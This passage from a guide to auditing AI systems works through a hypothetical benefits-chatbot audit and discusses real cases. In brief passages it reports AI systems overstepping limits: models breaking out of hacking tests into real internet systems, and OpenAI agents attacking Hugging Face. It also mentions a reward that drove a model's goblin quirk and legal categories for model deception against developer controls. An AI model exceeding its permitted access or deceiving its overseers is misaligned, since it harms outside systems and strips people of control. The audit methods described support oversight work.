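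A "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with that personality as without it ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5)). This counts against another explanation OpenAI considered, that the models had picked up a general internet fashion, because the mentions should then have been spread fairly evenly.

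To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creature words. The reward for being nerdy favoured outputs with those words in 76.2% of datasets. That didn't explain why goblins also appeared when nobody had chosen the nerdy personality, so OpenAI tracked mentions with and without it during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It also found many goblins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, which suggests how the behaviour was passed on.

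The evidence is strong because each step could have contradicted the theory. It is still weaker than a controlled experiment, since OpenAI doesn't report training two otherwise identical models with and without the reward. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March, but rose again with GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause. This is plausible, but it means the model's release couldn't test the repair.

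Outsiders could check more than usual in this case. OpenAI had told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins when it ran in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* includes an outsider's post about these instructions, dated the day before OpenAI published its explanation. OpenAI also published a command that removes the ban, so anyone could compare the model with and without it. This comparison shows whether the ban works, but not whether rewarding nerdiness caused the model to mention goblins so often.

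Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, also from spring 2026, is a better example of changing one factor at a time. Three changes had made the programming tool seem worse:

- From 4 March to 7 April, it put less reasoning effort into tasks by default.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour.
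- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction told the model to keep its answers short.

Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, that instruction reduced both tested models' performance by 3%. This is direct evidence that the instruction contributed to the harm, but Anthropic doesn't state how many tests it ran or how uncertain the 3% is, and one bad result among many could be due to chance. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes", so the instruction alone may be harmless.

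The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An internal experiment and an unrelated change to how the tool displays reasoning made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. Auditors should also insist on using that version when a developer offers them a special copy for testing.

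All four accounts come from the company that made the mistake. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since set out how it will investigate and disclose misbehaviour by its models. The first six cases under the new policy involve unreleased models or training runs, which outsiders can't test. A second, independent investigation helps more. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two independent research firms published technical reports on the same day as OpenAI, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Having outsiders review the company's reasoning takes less work. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* does this for a mistake in training, and mostly agrees with the original analysis.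 It also argues that AI companies should routinely seek outside opinions on whether their evidence supports their claims about risk.

### Testing the cause of the Spanish errors

The benefits assistant's software searches an index of the agency's documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to answer. When the auditors read the logs of the 36 wrong Spanish answers, they noticed that many of the passages contained rules the agency had since replaced, so the Spanish index was out of date.

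To test this suspicion, they set up two copies of release 4.1 on the same day, one with the old Spanish index and one with a new index built from the current documents. They changed nothing else, asked both copies all 400 Spanish questions, and had graders mark the answers without knowing which copy had produced them. The copy with the old index got the same 36 questions wrong as before. The copy with the new index answered 22 of them correctly, still got 14 wrong, and made no new errors.

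Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 22 improvements. If the index made no difference and answers just varied between runs, a changed answer would be as likely to get worse as to get better. The probability that all 22 changes were improvements would then be 1 in 2²², or about one in four million. This argument depends on the auditors having repeated all 400 questions, because no answer could have got worse if they had repeated only the 36 failures.

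The auditors can therefore conclude with high confidence that the outdated index caused 22 of the 36 errors, meaning that the assistant would have answered those questions correctly with a current index. They could test this with only grey-box access because they could change the part of the system that contained the suspected cause. The estimate for Spanish errors in general is less precise. The index explains 61% of the errors in the sample, with a 95% Wilson interval of 45% to 75%.

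The experiment does not show why the other 14 answers were wrong. Blaming the model's Spanish training text by elimination would be a mistake, because the assistant may also have misread correct passages, failed to find the right ones, or relied on current documents that contain translation errors. The logs could help distinguish these possibilities.

The auditors also can't claim that the agency has solved 61% of its problem. They used these 400 questions to find the fault, so they need new ones to prove that a refreshed index works for residents. They don't know why the index was out of date. If the agency refreshes it once and changes nothing else, the same errors will probably return when the rules next change.

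The cause entry in Finding 2 can now read:

> An outdated index of Spanish documents caused 22 of the 36 wrong answers. When the auditors replaced it with a current index in a copy of release 4.1 and changed nothing else, the assistant answered those 22 questions correctly and made no new errors. The auditors chose this test after seeing the results of the main test. They have not established why the index was out of date. The cause of the other 14 wrong answers is unknown. The auditors could not examine the model's Spanish training text, so they can neither confirm nor rule it out as a cause.

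## Estimating the impact on users and the deployment environment

Finding 2 now has an error rate and a partial cause, but officials who have to decide whether to keep the benefits assistant running will also want to know how many people it hurts, and how badly. The wrong answers in the test hurt nobody, because auditors had asked the questions. To estimate the harm to residents, the auditors need to combine the test results with facts about how people use the assistant:

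harmful failures per month = uses per month × failure rate in real use × share of failures that cause harm

The report should then describe how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it and who bears it. These should stay out of the multiplication, because averaging a lost month's income with a wasted bus fare would produce a number that describes neither harm.

### A month of wrong answers

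The agency's usage log shows about 200,000 questions a month, a quarter of them in Spanish. The auditors can apply the error rate for each language to its share of the questions:

| | English | Spanish | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a month | 150,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Error rate | 3.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answers a month | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| 95% interval | 2,900–7,000 | 3,300–6,100 | 6,500–11,500 |

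The system meets the agency's limit in English but not in Spanish, yet it gives about 4,500 wrong answers a month in each language. A favourable finding can therefore need an impact estimate as much as an unfavourable one. Someone who asks in Spanish is still three times as likely to get a wrong answer, which matters for fairness even though the totals are equal.

The combined rate of 4.5% is lower than the 5.4% in the test because 40% of the test questions were in Spanish, compared with 25% of real ones. This weighted rate is the right one for estimating the total number of wrong answers, but not for judging compliance. If the auditors know how often residents ask about each benefit, they can reweight the results by topic in the same way, but the estimate would be noisier because there are few test questions per topic.

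These estimates assume that the assistant fails as often in real use as it did in the test. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker et al., 2022) describes several reasons why medical AI often does worse after deployment. The patients or equipment may differ from those in the test data, and staff may trust the output too much or use the system for something else. A benefits chatbot has similar problems. Residents misspell words, mix languages and leave out facts that decide their eligibility. Their follow-up questions could correct an error or compound it.

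The best check is to grade a random sample of real conversations, if privacy rules allow it. Complaints are a poor substitute. In the internal audit of late reviews, residents had sent 240 reports of wrong answers in six months, or 40 a month. If the assistant was giving 9,000 wrong answers a month at the time, fewer than one in 200 led to a report.

### The errors that told people not to apply

Nine of the 36 wrong Spanish answers told eligible people not to apply. Nine out of 400 is 2.25%, and 2.25% of 50,000 questions is 1,125, so the assistant probably gives about 1,100 such answers a month. The 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 1.2% to 4.2%, which corresponds to roughly 600 to 2,100 answers. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

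- The 400 test questions resemble the ones residents ask in Spanish, including the proportion who are eligible for the benefit they ask about.
- 50,000 Spanish questions is a typical month.
- The assistant and its documents stay as they were during the test.
- The graders could tell from each question whether the person was eligible.

If one of them is badly wrong, the true figure could easily be outside the interval.

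The number of residents harmed is also likely to be lower than the number of these answers, because one resident may ask the same thing three times, and some will ignore the answer and apply anyway. The auditors have no data on how often either happens. If 10% of these answers stopped someone from applying, about 110 applications would be lost each month, and if 50% did, about 560. Combining those shares with the sampling interval gives a range from about 60 to 1,050. Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing what residents do next, so phoning a sample of them would probably improve the estimate more than asking the assistant another 400 questions.

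To turn the monthly figure into a total, the auditors also need to know when the errors began. If the assistant had been making them at the same rate for six months, it would have given nearly 7,000 faulty answers. An outdated index caused 22 of the 36 errors, and the agency's change log may show when the index went out of date.

How serious each case is depends on the benefit and on the rules for late claims. Losing a small travel discount for a month is less serious than being unable to pay the rent. If the agency backdates claims by up to three months, a resident who learns of the mistake within that time can recover the money, though she may already have lost her home. If she learns of it later, she permanently loses some of the money. The agency can therefore make the harm more reversible without changing the chatbot, by finding the affected people quickly or extending their deadline.

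The estimate also doesn't show how much harm switching off the assistant would prevent, because residents would phone instead, and staff make mistakes too. Liu and colleagues suggest weighing an AI system's errors against existing benchmarks, such as the error rates of human radiologists. If the agency has never measured its telephone staff's error rate, the auditors should say so rather than imply that they make none.

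### People who never used the assistant

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (May 2025), is guidance for organisations on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable applications could affect individuals and societies. Its headings for documenting an assessment include the deployment environment, with its geographical area and languages; the people directly affected and other interested parties; benefits and harms; failures and foreseeable misuse; and measures in response. The annexes include a template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits.

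ISO/IEC 42005 is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so the agency would normally do the impact assessment and the auditors would ask to see it. They could then compare the assessment's predictions with their own results. An assessment that named Spanish speakers as users but predicted equal service for them would be wrong. Because the standard is guidance, auditors shouldn't call a missing assessment a nonconformity unless another criterion requires one.

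The estimate for the benefits assistant changes when auditors consider people other than its users. Many people probably ask on behalf of a parent or a child. A social worker might give one answer to thirty families, so a single error in the log would affect all thirty. When someone doesn't claim a housing benefit, the rest of the household loses it too. Residents who distrust the assistant may phone the agency, and then everyone else waits longer. The auditors can't count all these people, but they can name the groups and explain whether each would raise or lower the estimate.

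Connections to other software can turn a wrong answer into a wrong action. The benefits assistant plays no part in officials' decisions, which limits the damage its errors can do. If the agency later let it close enquiries in the case-management system, and staff treated a closed enquiry as a withdrawn claim, some residents would lose claims they had already made, even if the error rate stayed the same. An impact statement should list what the system can write to, send or change, as well as what it can answer, and the auditors should redo the estimate when that list grows.

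### Safeguards around the model

A safeguard lowers the harm estimate only if it works on the failures in question. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone to apply, an official will probably reject the application, so the resident wastes an afternoon and the agency pays for processing the claim. If it wrongly tells someone not to apply, there is no application for an official to check. The officials' review therefore offers no protection against the nine worst errors, even though the agency might reasonably call it the main protection against the chatbot's mistakes.

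Auditors should also avoid counting a safeguard twice. The auditors here tested the assistant on the public website, so the error rates already include the effect of any software that filters or corrects its answers. Only safeguards that come after the answer, such as a telephone check, can reduce the estimate further. If they had tested the model alone, they would have needed to estimate the filter's effect separately.

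Auditors can multiply the failure rates of safeguards together only if the safeguards are independent. If half of residents notice a warning and half check with staff, independence would mean that a quarter of the errors get through. But people who ignore warnings are probably also less likely to phone staff. In the extreme case where the same half do both, half the errors get through. Without data on the overlap, the auditors should give the whole range.

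With all this in hand, they can rewrite the effect and grade in Finding 2:

> Effect: The assistant receives about 50,000 questions a month in Spanish and answers about 4,500 of them wrongly. Of the 36 wrong answers in the test, nine told eligible people not to apply. This implies about 1,100 such answers a month (95% interval roughly 600 to 2,100), if residents' questions resemble the test questions and the assistant does not change. The auditors do not know how many residents acted on these answers. Officials do not see these cases, because no application reaches them. Some residents can recover the money through a late claim, but those who learn of the mistake too late cannot.  
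> Grade: The release does not meet the requirement. The potential harm remains high.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Auditors can also look for failures they have not observed by using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method for finding out how a process could fail before it does. The team maps the process step by step. For each step, it lists what could go wrong, what might cause it, what would follow and what would catch it. It then ranks the failures to decide which to deal with first.

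Liu and colleagues build FMEA into their framework for auditing medical AI. The auditors first define what the system is for, then map the system and the clinical task around it, collect documents and data, test the system and plan how to reduce the risks. The map of the clinical task covers factors that make errors more likely, existing safeguards, and what happens to the patient if nobody notices an error. Hospital staff often can't alter the AI, but they can still lower the risk because they may control which patients it is used for and who checks the result.

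Teams often rank failures by a risk priority number, which is the product of three scores, usually from 1 to 10:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means that the failure would probably escape notice. Suppose one failure could kill someone but is rare and easy to catch, so it scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. Another is moderate in all three respects and scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The team would deal with the moderate failure first, even though only the other could kill someone.

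The scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A severity of 10 is not necessarily two and a half times as bad as a 4. Shorter scales have the same problem. In Liu and colleagues' example, an audit of software that detects hip fractures, auditors scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. They left out detection because staff could not easily detect most of the failures, so nearly all would have had the same score. If we multiply the two remaining scores, a failure that could cause death but happens at most once in six months gets 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a failure that injures nobody but happens several times a day.

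Liu and colleagues warn that the number is arbitrary, does not measure safety and should not have a threshold for acceptable risk. They recommend using it only to rank risks and as a baseline for later audits. This is sensible, but the method still fails in the examples above because it ranks the risks in the wrong order.

Some industries have changed the scoring. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the number in their joint handbook with a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority and gives severity the most weight. But for product designs, a deadly failure rated as rare and easy to catch (10, 2, 2) still gets the same low priority as a failure rated 4, 4, 4. This is reasonable when engineers have years of data on a part, but less so when someone has guessed how often a new chatbot will fail. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a version for hospitals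 that multiplies only severity and probability, then uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether an effective control already exists, to decide whether a failure needs action.

AI auditors can often avoid scores because they have measured rates. On the hip-fracture scale, 600 and 2,100 harmful answers a month would both get the top score for occurrence, so scoring would hide the difference between them. The auditors could instead rank the common failures by the estimated number of people harmed, grouped by severity. Failures so bad that they should never happen belong on a separate list with no score. Liu and colleagues give the example of surgery on the wrong limb. For the assistant, the list might include telling someone fleeing violence that no emergency help exists. The auditors would test for each failure on this list directly and report even one occurrence.

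### When a finding becomes a reportable incident

Some harms trigger a legal duty to notify the authorities, and the deadlines can be shorter than the time it takes to finish an audit report. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
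- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents, normally to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. Illinois's law on frontier AI has a much narrower category, the "critical safety incident". The deadlines are:

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
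| EU AI Act | Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

The deadlines for reporting an incident are outer limits. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report immediately once it has established that the AI system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, so an auditor's email about a harmful failure could start that period. Auditors should pass on such findings at once and record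 the date. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the alterations to consider. An agency that rushed to replace an outdated index could destroy the evidence of what went wrong, so it should save a copy of the old index and the logs, and notify the authorities, before making the change.

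It isn't clear whether the errors in Finding 2 would count as a serious incident if the agency were in Europe. The assistant would have to count as high-risk, which is borderline, and the errors would have to lead to one of the listed harms. Under the draft guidance, indirect causes count, such as a credit score that leads a bank to refuse a loan. But breaches of fundamental rights are reportable only if they interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. Turning away about 1,100 eligible people a month, all of them Spanish speakers, might qualify. The estimate isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't identify any real person who lost a benefit. The auditors should give the agency the figures and ask it to search its logs for actual cases.

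For now the question is hypothetical even in Europe, because the EU adopted a delay to its high-risk rules on 8 July 2026. The amending regulation in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, moves them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if they were already on the market or in use before the rules start to apply. The amendment does not set a new date for incident reporting, but it postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably won't cover any systems before those rules take effect. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* also gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting, and still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft.

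In Illinois the 72 hours begin when a frontier developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, as Cooley explains. The developer must tell the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text from the Illinois General Assembly covers four kinds of event:

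- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Wrong answers about benefits would not count as reportable incidents, however many people they hurt. The fourth kind of incident excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so an auditor who elicits deception this way has a finding but not a reportable incident. If the same behaviour appeared in the developer's logs of ordinary use, it might have to be reported within three days.

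Law firms disagree about when the Illinois Act takes effect. Cooley gives 1 January 2028, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027. The earlier date seems more likely for incident reports, because the Act specifies 2028 for safety frameworks and audits but not for incident reports. A developer would be unwise to rely on the later date.

### When the test itself causes harm

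Auditors' tests can also affect real systems. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of hacking tests run by two outside evaluators and reached real systems on the internet. One evaluator had deliberately given the models internet access, while the other had meant to isolate them but misconfigured the test environment. Both had used reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the incidents don't show how the models behave in ordinary use.

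An audit report has to disclose any effects the test had on outside systems, even when they embarrass the auditors. It should state which systems the test reached, what changed there, how the auditors noticed, when they stopped the test and whether they told the owners. If the test went beyond the plan, the report should also list this as a protocol deviation and explain whether the affected runs still count towards the results. The auditors may have to withhold technical details that would help an attacker, but they should still disclose that the incident happened.

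Testing the benefits assistant poses smaller risks of the same kind. The auditors sent at least 1,000 questions through the public website, about 0.5% of a month's traffic, so the agency should exclude these questions from its usage figures. If the assistant could book appointments, test questions could take slots that residents needed. The auditors would then have to cancel every test booking and report how many they made and how long each one blocked a slot.

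## The overall conclusion, the auditee's response and publication

The auditors of the benefits assistant have a favourable finding for English, an unfavourable one for Spanish, and three transcripts in which the assistant asked claimants for their bank details. Many readers will read only the conclusion, so the auditors have to summarise all this in a sentence or two that a legislator could quote without misleading anyone.

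To reach the overall conclusion, auditors use the findings to answer each question in their scope statement and consider how much any failure matters to readers. They don't count findings, because an audit with nine favourable findings can still deserve an unfavourable conclusion if the tenth is that people are losing their income. The bank-details transcripts don't help answer any of the scope questions, so the auditors leave them out of the conclusion and put a pointer to them beside it.

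### Four conclusions and two tests

ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for assurance, provides for four kinds of conclusion. An unmodified conclusion is favourable without reservation. A qualified conclusion is favourable "except for" a stated problem. An adverse conclusion means that the subject of the audit did not meet the criteria. In a disclaimer, the auditors give no conclusion because they lack the evidence for one.

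Auditors choose the overall conclusion by asking whether a problem is material and whether it is pervasive. A problem is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. It is pervasive if it affects more than particular aspects of what the auditors examined, or if the one aspect it affects is a substantial part of the whole.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
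|---|---|---|
| The auditors found a failure | Qualified: "except for" the failure | Adverse |
| The auditors could not get enough evidence | Qualified: "except for the possible effects" of what they could not check | Disclaimer |

If a problem isn't material, the conclusion stays unmodified, though the report can still list the finding. Suppose a very large test had shown a Spanish error rate of 5.2%. The agency would have exceeded its own limit, but probably nobody would switch off the assistant over 0.2 percentage points. The auditors could call the excess immaterial, provided they had set this tolerance before testing and disclosed it. They would also have to consider small problems together, because several can add up to a material one.

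The second row of the table would apply if the agency's website had blocked the auditors after 40 Spanish questions, three of which the assistant got wrong. The 95% interval for the error rate would run from 2.6% to 19.9%, so the auditors could not say whether the assistant met the limit in Spanish. They could still give a favourable conclusion on English. If the website had blocked them equally early in both languages, they would have to disclaim a conclusion. Auditors must not use a disclaimer to avoid reporting bad news. Under ISAE 3000, auditors who lack some of the evidence must still describe any material failure they know about.

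An unmodified conclusion can also accompany a bad result. If the agency published a Spanish error rate of 9% and hired accountants to check the figure, the accountants could conclude without reservation that it was correct. Their conclusion would be about the figure, not the chatbot, and many readers would miss this distinction unless the report stated it.

### The conclusion on the benefits assistant

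The Spanish failure is clearly material. The error rate is almost twice the limit, and the assistant probably gives about 1,100 answers a month that tell eligible people not to apply. Officials who knew this might well add a warning or switch off the Spanish version.

It is less clear whether the failure is pervasive. It affects only Spanish, which accounts for a quarter of the questions but half of the wrong answers, and it means the assistant missed one of the two limits it had to meet. A qualified conclusion seems better here because the auditors can say exactly where the problem lies, and people who ask in English can rely on the favourable part. An auditor could also defend an adverse conclusion, which would be the right one if most residents asked in Spanish.

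ISAE 3000 also allows a separate conclusion on each aspect of the subject, much as auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act do for each duty. The conclusion would then be unmodified for English and adverse for Spanish, and nobody would have to decide whether a quarter of the questions is a "substantial part". This is probably the most informative arrangement, but if legislators want a single conclusion, it has to contain both results.

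The overall conclusion should not contain an average. From the combined error rate of 4.5%, the agency could truthfully announce that more than 95% of answers are right, without mentioning Spanish. An average can also improve without any answer getting better. If wrong answers drove Spanish speakers away and their questions fell from 50,000 to 20,000 a month, the combined rate would fall to 3.7% (6,300 ÷ 170,000).

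Even "except in Spanish" could mislead, because it suggests that Spanish is one of many languages. The assistant has only two. The conclusion could read:

> The auditors give a qualified conclusion. In their opinion, release 4.1 of the benefits assistant met the agency's limit of 5% wrong answers from 5 to 16 October 2026 in English, but not in Spanish, its only other language. In Spanish, 36 of 400 answers (9.0%) were wrong. The auditors consider this failure material because such errors can stop eligible people from claiming a benefit. They do not consider it pervasive because it affects one language, which accounts for about a quarter of residents' questions. In three answers, the assistant asked claimants for their bank details. The auditors did not investigate this further and describe it under "Other Related Matters".

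### The factual accuracy review

Before publication, auditors send the draft to the auditee to check for mistakes. The auditee may correct facts such as dates, names, version numbers and descriptions of how the system works. It may also submit new evidence, which can change a finding if the auditors check the evidence and agree. The auditee may not rewrite the criteria after seeing the results, soften a grade or choose the wording of the conclusion.

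The auditors should keep a log of the comments and what they did about each. For the benefits assistant, it might look like this:

| The agency's comment | The auditors' decision |
|---|---|
| The draft gives 55,000 Spanish questions a month, but the usage log shows 50,000. | Accepted. The estimate of answers that told eligible people not to apply falls from about 1,240 to 1,100 a month. |
| Four of the 36 wrong answers were right under the rules in force until 8 October. | Rejected. The auditors asked all four questions after that date. Without these errors the rate would still be 8.0% (5.7–11.1%), which exceeds the limit. |
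| The conclusion should begin with the combined error rate of 4.5%. | Rejected. The limit applies to each language. |
| The agency plans to replace the Spanish index. | Added to the agency's response. The finding describes October and does not change. |

The second entry shows readers how much the dispute matters, so they don't have to settle it themselves. An auditee also has no reason to look for mistakes in its favour. The agency will point out right answers that the graders marked wrong, but it is unlikely to point out wrong answers that they marked right. If the auditors had accepted its point about the old rules, they would have had to re-mark every answer that those rules affected, including the ones marked right.

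Under the Yellow Book, the US standard for government audits, auditors who disagree with the officials' comments must explain why in the report. If the officials refuse to comment or take unreasonably long, the auditors may publish without their comments and say so, which stops an agency from delaying a report by ignoring it. The best place for a remaining disagreement is directly after the finding:

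> The agency accepts the error rate but considers the potential harm medium, because residents can also ask by telephone. The auditors are keeping the grade at high, which in this report means that eligible people could lose a benefit. They reply that someone the assistant has told not to apply has little reason to phone.

Early in 2026, the evaluator METR studied how four AI companies use their own AI agents and whether those agents could start operating without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies received a draft one week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. In earlier work, companies could approve certain reports.

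METR openly acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A review should remove claims that can't be defended, but readers can't tell whether the relationships influenced the decision. A log of the comments would help. Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Auditors who offer such an exit should at least publish how many companies used it.

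Auditors sometimes revise a report after issuing it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. METR later updated its review, but kept the original public and added an appendix on the differences, so readers can check whether its judgment changed or only the wording.

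### What to redact, and how to tell readers

Auditees and auditors have three good reasons to withhold parts of a report. A description of how the auditors got past a safeguard could help attackers. Commercial secrets could help a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information on computing power and training as examples of such secrets. Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, which makes the test useless for the next audit.

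The last reason is strong for a test that experts spent months writing, but weak for the test of the benefits assistant, because the auditors drew its questions from past enquiries and can easily draw new ones. They can therefore publish all 1,000 questions once they have removed personal data.

Redaction is difficult because secret material is often what readers need most. A person who knew of past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence for judging a model's risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that the science of assessing whether humans could lose control of AI is at an early stage, that it has no settled methods, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity,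 argues that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

This seems right. Investors never see the working papers from a financial audit either, but they know roughly which checks the auditor had to make. With a new kind of AI risk, two competent auditors could disagree about the same evidence, so readers lose more when they can't see it.

Redaction also differs from the missing evidence that leads to a disclaimer. If a company refuses to show the auditors its training records, they may have to limit their conclusion. If the company lets them see the records but removes the records from the report, their conclusion can stand, because only the readers are missing information. Readers can't tell which of the two happened if the report says only that "some information was unavailable".

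One way to reduce the damage is to issue the report in tiers, but this protects the public only if someone who gets the full text has both the power and the motive to object to a bad redaction. A company's board may have the power but little motive to do so.

Another is for the auditors to compare both versions and state whether the public one is fair. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) did this for a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR saw the text with and without redactions, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Not every review includes this check. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, METR says it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence, although it had seen some of that evidence.

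Auditors can also describe what they or the company removed. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the cuts in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of the cuts had affected the conclusions or the tone. The list takes only three lines and shows readers what kind of material is missing without revealing anything sensitive, but it would have been better in the report itself.

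If the auditors and the company can't agree on a redaction, an arbitrator could decide. The contract would have to name the arbitrator before the audit begins, since afterwards the company could reject every candidate. The arbitrator would need permission to read the disputed passage, enough expertise to judge it, and a short deadline, because a report on a model is much less useful once the company has replaced the model. The auditors could publish the number of disputes and who won them.

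### The terms OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters reported on 13 October, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. These sources said the companies feared that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to another. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

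*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two sources, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms as they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts.

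Unnamed sources may have their own interests in a negotiation, and the companies may since have dropped the demands these sources describe. But Anthropic's reply confirms an important part of their account. A right to sign off a report allows Anthropic to block it, and Anthropic applies this right to new firms, which are least able to refuse. Newcomers may make more mistakes about how its models work, but a factual accuracy review would deal with those without giving the company a veto. Any report that needed such approval should disclose this on the first page.

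OpenAI's position is closer to normal practice, though a lot depends on who decides whether a cut is large. Evaluators should be free to disclose every cut, including small ones, and to say whether it affects a conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most prominent test so far of how these arrangements work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

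Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Taken literally, this means that without AI's contribution, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast.

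The published evidence doesn't establish how much progress has sped up. As Brinsa recounts, METR used an index that combines many benchmarks and found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the index could conclude that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had almost tripled. METR's more confident answer of "about twice" also rests on evidence that the public can't see.

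Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems), notes that the missing parts include an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

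METR explained all this in a notice above the findings and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, it also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It is hard to see how METR could have been clearer within the terms it had accepted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

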